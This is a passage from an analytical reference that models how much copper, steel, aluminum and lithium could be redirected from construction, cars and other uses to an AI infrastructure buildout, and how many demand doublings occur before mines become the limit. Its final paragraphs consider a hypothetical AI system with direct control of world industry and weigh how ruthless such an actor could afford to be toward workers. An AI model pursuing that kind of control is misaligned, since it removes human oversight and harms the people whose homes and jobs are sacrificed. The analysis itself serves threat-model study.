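| Aluminum | Sheet and extrusions, new metal from smelters | Conductor beyond today's 8 million tonnes, 1 to 2 years |
| Lithium | LFP cells from car plants | LFP cells from nickel-based lines, 1 to 1.5 years |

Metal freed faster than factories can use it would pile up in warehouses, as copper did when American traders stockpiled it in 2025. The world's turbine makers can supply enough gas turbines to power about 50 gigawatts of new data centers a year. That buildout would take about 2.2 million tonnes of copper, less than 8 percent of refined output. Until turbine output grows, closing more car plants or halting more apartment blocks to free copper would help only if the buildout also used solar panels, engines or power taken from other users.

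## What share could be redirected in a year, and when mines would become the limit

A buildout would probably run short of turbines before copper. After that, or sooner if it used solar panels or truck engines instead, its size would depend on how much metal other users could give up. That depends on what they use the metal for and who orders the redirection.

The redirectable share is the yearly rate at which an actor could be redirecting metal by the end of twelve months. The amount redirected during those months would be smaller, perhaps half as much, because orders take time to write and mills first finish the jobs they have started.

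### What could stop within twelve months

Construction uses the most metal, but it would free up steel sooner than copper or aluminum. Builders put in reinforcing bars and beams in the first months, and wiring, pipes and window frames near the end. A ban on new buildings would cut demand for steel within weeks, but demand for copper and aluminum would last a year or more while crews finished the buildings already under way. Getting the copper sooner would mean leaving buildings half finished, which wastes the steel and concrete already in them.

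Some construction can't stop. A house with a burst pipe or dangerous wiring needs repair, and the buildout needs roads, factories and housing for its workers. The steel figures include all of these, so a smaller share of construction steel can be redirected.

Production of cars and appliances can stop almost completely, as it did in the United States in 1942. The exceptions are trucks, ambulances, replacement refrigerators and spare parts, and demand for parts would rise as cars aged. Workers would also need transport to the building sites.

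Aluminum packaging is harder to cut. Food cans and the foil around medicines would still be needed. Drinks could go into glass, paper, plastic or steel containers, which Merrill lists as substitutes, but fewer old cans would then come back for remelting.

The buildout itself needs most machinery, grids and power plants, so an actor could cancel presses for closed car plants and power lines to suburbs that nobody is building, but not much more. Military equipment would probably be exempt. Yergin and colleagues call defense demand inelastic, and their forecast implies that defense uses only about 0.3 million tonnes of copper a year.

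The next table gives this reference's own estimates of these limits for four degrees of severity. Any of the shares could be wrong by a third or more. A mild program bans some cars, some appliances and the least urgent new buildings. A firm one resembles the American orders of early 1942 but lets builders finish what they have started. A severe one leaves many buildings unfinished. An extreme one stops nearly everything that people can live without for a year or two.

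| Share of each use that could move within a year | Mild | Firm | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel in buildings, roads and bridges | 10% | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| Copper and aluminum in buildings | 5% | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| Road vehicles, appliances and consumer goods, with their batteries | 30% | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Aluminum packaging | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Machinery, ships, trains and aircraft | 0% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
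| Grids, power plants, grid batteries, electrical equipment | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Everything else except defense and data centers | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% |

These shares must be applied to the tonnage of each use. For copper, the count by Yergin and colleagues is more useful than the study group's shares, which combine consumer goods, cooling and electronics. The study group's shares may also be slightly out of date, because UNCTAD gives the same figures for 2023 that Natural Resources Canada gives for 2024. The aluminum calculation assumes that two thirds of the metal used in transport goes into cars.

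Two recent figures narrow the earlier ranges for lithium. Australian Mining's *Global battery demand opens door for Australian lithium value-add* cites the IEA as saying that more than 70 percent of lithium-ion batteries go into electric vehicles. S&P Global reports a forecast that storage batteries will need 209,000 tonnes of lithium in 2026, 3 percent less than in 2025. That figure is plausible only if it is measured in lithium carbonate equivalent, in which case storage used about 40,000 tonnes of lithium in 2025. The calculation therefore assigns 170,000 tonnes to vehicles, 40,000 to storage and 21,000 to electronics.

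### What each actor could redirect

A government would face courts, lobbyists and requests for exemptions, so its low, middle and high cases are the mild, firm and severe programs. An actor with direct control of industry would face none of these, so its cases are the firm, severe and extreme programs.

A buyer can't choose which uses stop, so the estimate for a buyer depends on price. It assumes that the buyer doubles the price of a metal and that governments would step in if the price went higher. Higher prices freed little aluminum in the United States in 2025. Merrill estimates that the average US price rose by 39 percent and consumption fell by 2 percent, which implies an elasticity of about −0.07 even if the price caused the whole decline. S&P Global also found that demand held steady that year despite a 50 percent tariff, though large buyers in transport, construction and packaging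 expect to cut back. American factories used 8 percent more refined copper in 2025, according to Flanagan, while its price rose by 14 percent.

Doubling a metal's price frees 5 percent of its output at an elasticity of −0.07, 13 percent at −0.2 and 24 percent at −0.4. The table uses these values for all four metals, but they probably overstate how much lithium a higher price would free. In Jaskula's figures, the price of lithium carbonate rose more than fivefold between 2021 and 2022, yet battery makers bought more of it.

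| Redirectable share, low / middle / high | World use, million tonnes | Buyer | Governments acting together | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1,718 | 5 / 13 / 24% | 10 / 19 / 34% | 19 / 34 / 52% |
| Copper | 28 | 5 / 13 / 24% | 8 / 16 / 32% | 16 / 32 / 48% |
| Aluminum | 71 | 5 / 13 / 24% | 9 / 18 / 34% | 18 / 34 / 51% |
| Lithium | 0.263 | 5 / 13 / 24% | 22 / 38 / 55% | 38 / 55 / 70% |

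In the middle case, direct control would redirect 9 million tonnes of copper, with 4.3 million coming from vehicles, appliances and cooling equipment, 3 million from buildings, and the rest from machinery and grids. More than half of the steel would come from construction, and more than nine tenths of the lithium would come from vehicles and electronics. The steel figures are up to a tenth too high, because car plants already return roughly a third of their sheet to steelworks as scrap.

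*AI 2027* gives no comparable shares, so past changes in metal use are the best check on these estimates. In the recession year of 2009, American steel use fell by about 40 percent and refined copper use by nearly a fifth. The copper drop is slightly larger than the middle case for governments. The American military probably took more than 40 percent of the country's metal by 1943, after about two years of buildup. The high case for direct control has a larger share redirected in one year, so it depends on an actor far better organized than any wartime government.

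Some metal is already shifting between industries without any plan. S&P Global reports that data centers and electrical uses are driving US aluminum demand while construction and car making falter. When other industries are weak, a buyer can redirect more metal in a year than an elasticity estimate would imply.

### The same orders in one country

The column for governments acting together describes a case that may never happen, so the next table applies the same shares to the United States alone, using the breakdowns of metal use by Flanagan, Merrill and Tuck (2026), in *Iron and Steel*. Distributors and processors take 37 percent of American steel shipments, and the table is based on the assumption that they resell this steel in the same proportions as the rest of the shipments.

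| United States, million tonnes a year | Use in 2025 | Government, low / middle / high | Direct control, low / middle / high | Net imports, share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 95 | 13 / 23 / 39 | 23 / 39 / 55 | 13% |
| Copper | 2.2 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.8 / 1.2 | 57% |
| Aluminum | 5.7 | 0.6 / 1.2 / 2.1 | 1.2 / 2.1 / 3.1 | 60% |

In the middle case, an American government order would free enough copper each year for about 9 gigawatts of gas-powered data centers, half of what the world now builds annually. The country's net imports of refined copper were about 1.6 million tonnes in 2025, four times the amount the order would free. The 57 percent in the table is lower than that total implies because it leaves out imports that went into storage. Keeping Chile and Canada as suppliers would matter more to an American buildout than closing every car plant, since Chile supplies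 68 percent of imported refined copper and Canada supplies 56 percent of imported aluminum.

Steel is different because American mills had 23 million tonnes of unused crude steel capacity in 2025, the same amount that the government could redirect in the middle case. Tuck puts output at 82 million tonnes and capacity at 105 million. Some of the idle plants would be slow to restart, and owners have shut several indefinitely, but one Illinois mill that can make 2.7 million tonnes a year was due to stay in working order.

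The United States has very little lithium to redirect. It imported about 3,800 tonnes in 2025, about 1 percent of world output, and most of the lithium Americans use arrives inside finished batteries. The government could order storage batteries from domestic cell plants, but it would then depend on foreign powder and chemicals.

China's mills use about 16 million tonnes of refined copper a year, so a government order that freed the middle share of 16 percent would yield 2.6 million tonnes, more than six times as much as the American order. A buyer, unlike a government, could bid for copper in both countries at once, as long as they allowed exports.

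### How many doublings redirection allows

Let S be a metal's yearly output and r the redirectable share, so that rS is the tonnage an actor can redirect each year. AI infrastructure uses A tonnes a year today, and its use doubles every T years. After t years it uses A × 2^(t/T). Redirected metal runs out when this amount reaches rS, and solving for t gives:

t = T × log2(rS/A)

The logarithm is the number of times A has to double to reach rS. Suppose the world uses 28 million tonnes of copper a year, an actor can redirect 25 percent of it, and AI infrastructure uses 1 million tonnes. Then rS is 7 million tonnes, and log2(7) is about 2.8. If AI demand doubles every year, it reaches the limit after about 2.8 years.

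Doubling the redirectable share, for example from 20 to 40 percent of the world's copper, postpones the mine limit by only one doubling time. Halving A has the same effect. With r at 50 percent, rS is 14 million tonnes and mines become the limit after 3.8 doublings.

AI infrastructure also keeps the metal it already uses, so the total it can draw on is rS + A. In the example, the total is 8 million tonnes, or three doublings. The next table includes this correction. For copper, A is the 1.1 million tonnes that Yergin and colleagues estimate for all data centers and their power supply in 2025. For the other metals, A is the amount needed for 18 gigawatts a year of gas-powered data centers.

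| Doublings before the limit, middle case (low to high) | A, million tonnes | Buyer | Governments | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.1 | 2.1 (1.2–2.8) | 2.4 (1.6–3.2) | 3.2 (2.4–3.7) |
| Lithium | 0.0027 | 3.8 (2.6–4.6) | 5.2 (4.5–5.8) | 5.8 (5.2–6.1) |
| Aluminum | 0.65 | 3.9 (2.7–4.8) | 4.4 (3.4–5.3) | 5.3 (4.4–5.8) |
| Steel | 2.1 | 6.8 (5.4–7.6) | 7.3 (6.4–8.1) | 8.1 (7.3–8.7) |

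Copper is the first metal to become the limit for every actor. An actor with direct control of the world's industry can redirect two and a half times as much copper as a rich buyer, but this gives it only about one more doubling.

The value of A may be too high. The IEA, cited in Reuters, expects AI data centers to use only 1 to 2 percent of the world's copper demand in 2030, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes. If the true figure today is half of 1.1 million tonnes, copper mine supply would become the limit about one doubling later.

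The choice of power supply matters more. If every new data center ran on solar panels and 16 hours of batteries, lithium would be the limit. In the middle case, an actor with direct control could redirect enough lithium for 57 gigawatts a year, only 1.7 doublings above today's 18. Using four hours of batteries and gas plants for the rest of the night would add nearly two doublings.

### From doublings to years

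How long the metal lasts depends mostly on the doubling time, and estimates vary widely. Davidson and Hadshar expect the first doubling of robots to take about a year, and note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled roughly every two years. Yergin and colleagues expect AI training center capacity to grow by 24 percent a year, which doubles it every 3.2 years. But they expect the copper demand of all data centers to rise only from 1.1 to 2.5 million tonnes by 2040, which works out to a doubling every 13 years.

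| Years until redirected copper runs out, middle case | Buyer | Governments | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 months | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Doubling every year | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 4.2 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Doubling every 3.2 years | 6.8 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Doubling every 13 years | 27 | 30 | 41 |

These times assume that the actor reaches its full redirectable share by the time it needs it. That assumption fails at a doubling every three months, because the copper would run out before the first year of redirection ended.

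With a doubling every year, an actor with direct control would have 3.2 years before the redirected copper ran out. That is close to the time it takes to expand a copper mine or build one that engineers have already designed, so new copper would begin to arrive at about that point if the work started on the first day. A group of governments would have 2.4 years, which is about how long construction takes and leaves no time to reach full output.

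A copper mine takes 16 years to go from discovery to production. Redirected copper can meet growing demand for that long only if demand doubles no more than once every five years for an actor with direct control of the copper, or once every seven or eight years for one that has to buy it. Ordinary forecasts show data center demand for copper growing more slowly than that, which would give new mines time to open, but a robot economy that doubled every year would not.

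New mines would also have to be very large. By the time an actor with direct control reached the copper limit, AI infrastructure would be using about 10 million tonnes of copper a year. The next doubling would need another 10 million tonnes a year, which is 44 percent of the copper mined worldwide today. If every mine doubled its output and all the extra copper went to AI infrastructure, that would allow only 1.7 more doublings. New mines are less helpful for the same reason that errors in r are unimportant.

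A buildout of that size would be 150 to 230 gigawatts a year, depending on its power supply. That is three to five times what the output of today's turbine makers could power. Copper would probably become the limit only after power equipment factories had expanded a great deal.

Mines are much less likely to limit the supply of the other three metals. World lithium output rose by 31 percent in 2025, according to Jaskula, and the extra 68,000 tonnes would supply about 27 gigawatts of solar-powered data centers. Merrill describes the world's bauxite as sufficient "well into the future", so shortages of smelters and electricity would limit aluminum first. Steel would last for more than seven doublings in the middle case for governments, long after a copper shortage had stopped the buildout.

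### What it would cost everyone else

The redirected metal in these tables comes from homes, cars and appliances that people would otherwise have bought. In the severe program, construction loses 3 million tonnes of copper a year. Yergin and colleagues estimate that a typical eight-story building contains 20 tonnes, so the loss equals the copper in 150,000 such buildings. If each had 50 apartments, 7.5 million homes a year would go unfinished or unbuilt. A gigawatt of gas-powered data center contains as much copper as 2,200 of those buildings.

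People can stay in their existing homes, but the need for new ones keeps growing. The average household has shrunk from 3.5 people in 2000 to fewer than three, according to Yergin and colleagues, so the number of households rises faster than the population. Losing one year of building would raise rents and increase crowding, and losing several would cause a serious housing crisis, especially in countries where cities are growing quickly.

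The same program would cut car production from 90 million to about 27 million a year, which is easier to bear while existing cars keep running.

Job losses would be more immediate. The United States has roughly 8 million construction workers and 1 million people who make cars and car parts. If a firm program idled a fifth of the construction workers and half of the car workers, about 2 million people would need other work. That is a little over 1 percent of the workforce, not counting car dealers and suppliers. The severe program would idle nearly twice as many. The American steel, aluminum and copper industries employ about 190,000 people, according to Tuck, Merrill and Flanagan, and nearly all of them would keep their jobs.

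A buildout would employ many of the idle builders, since data centers need electricians and pipefitters, and a worker shortage already limits production of grid equipment. But the new jobs would not be in the same towns, and an assembly worker can't become an electrician in a month. A government that paid people's wages while they moved and retrained would reduce the harm, though an indifferent actor might not do this.

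If a buyer redirected the metals, the costs would appear as higher prices. If the copper price doubled from its level of November 30, 2026, other users would pay about $280 billion more a year for the copper they still bought. Most of that would go to mining companies and the countries that tax them. The users with the least money, many of them in poor countries, would be the first to stop buying. Yergin and colleagues describe Africa, with almost a fifth of the world's population, as badly short of electricity. A price high enough to free copper for data centers would make some new grids and air conditioners unaffordable there and in other poor regions, and some people would die in heat waves as a result.

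Substituting other materials could reduce all of these losses. Half a tonne of aluminum carries as much current as a tonne of copper, though in a thicker wire. Yergin and colleagues say copper would be easiest to replace in air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and construction. If builders switched a quarter of their copper to aluminum, they would free 1.9 million tonnes of copper, use less than 1 million tonnes of aluminum, and build just as many homes. The switch would require changes to building codes and training for electricians, because badly made aluminum connections can overheat. Yergin and colleagues doubt that much easy substitution remains, but they are describing what companies will do at market prices.

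### Who could refuse

Chile and Peru mine about a third of the world's copper and use little of it themselves, so they would welcome a buyer who doubled the price, but they would have much less reason to obey a foreign government that told them where to send it. China refines nearly half of the world's copper and is building its own AI infrastructure. If it kept that copper at home, a buyer elsewhere would have about half as much to draw on and would reach the limit of supply roughly one doubling time sooner.

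Steel producers could also refuse, since 26 percent of the world's finished steel crossed a border in 2025, according to the World Steel Association. Their refusal would matter less, because the buildout needs so little steel.

Domestic resistance might be stronger. In wartime, people accepted limits on cars and building because they thought their country's survival depended on them. Voters would be less willing to give up homes so that technology companies could build data centers. In 2026 the American government put off even a copper tariff before an election, a far milder measure than any program in the table. A democratic government would probably get no further than the mild case unless people saw a military threat.

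An actor that could overcome all this resistance would need redirection less, because it could also shorten the delays that hold up new mines. A government that can ban car production can also grant permits for mines within its borders, though not for foreign mines such as those in Chile. An actor with direct control would need redirected copper for only three or four years if it started with deposits that companies have already drilled. A buyer can't shorten the delays, so it would need redirected copper for the longest time.

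Such an actor might also get more out of existing mines. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI systems directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, by making each worker twice as productive, running firms three times as well and moving office workers into manual jobs. Mines would gain much less, because their grinding mills already run day and night and better management can't increase the ore's copper content. Even a 10 percent increase in mine output would add 2.3 million tonnes of copper a year, twice what data centers use now. If all of it went to AI infrastructure when redirected copper ran out, an actor with direct control could expand that infrastructure by about a third of a doubling.

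Direct control may also be less complete than assumed in the tables. Until robots can do most physical work, an AI system that ran the world's factories would still need millions of people to drive trucks, wire buildings and repair furnaces. If it took away their housing and their families' jobs, they could strike or sabotage the plants, and a halted smelter is expensive to restart. Even a ruthless actor would therefore have a practical reason to choose the firm program over the extreme one, though it would give up about 1.4 doublings of copper by doing so.
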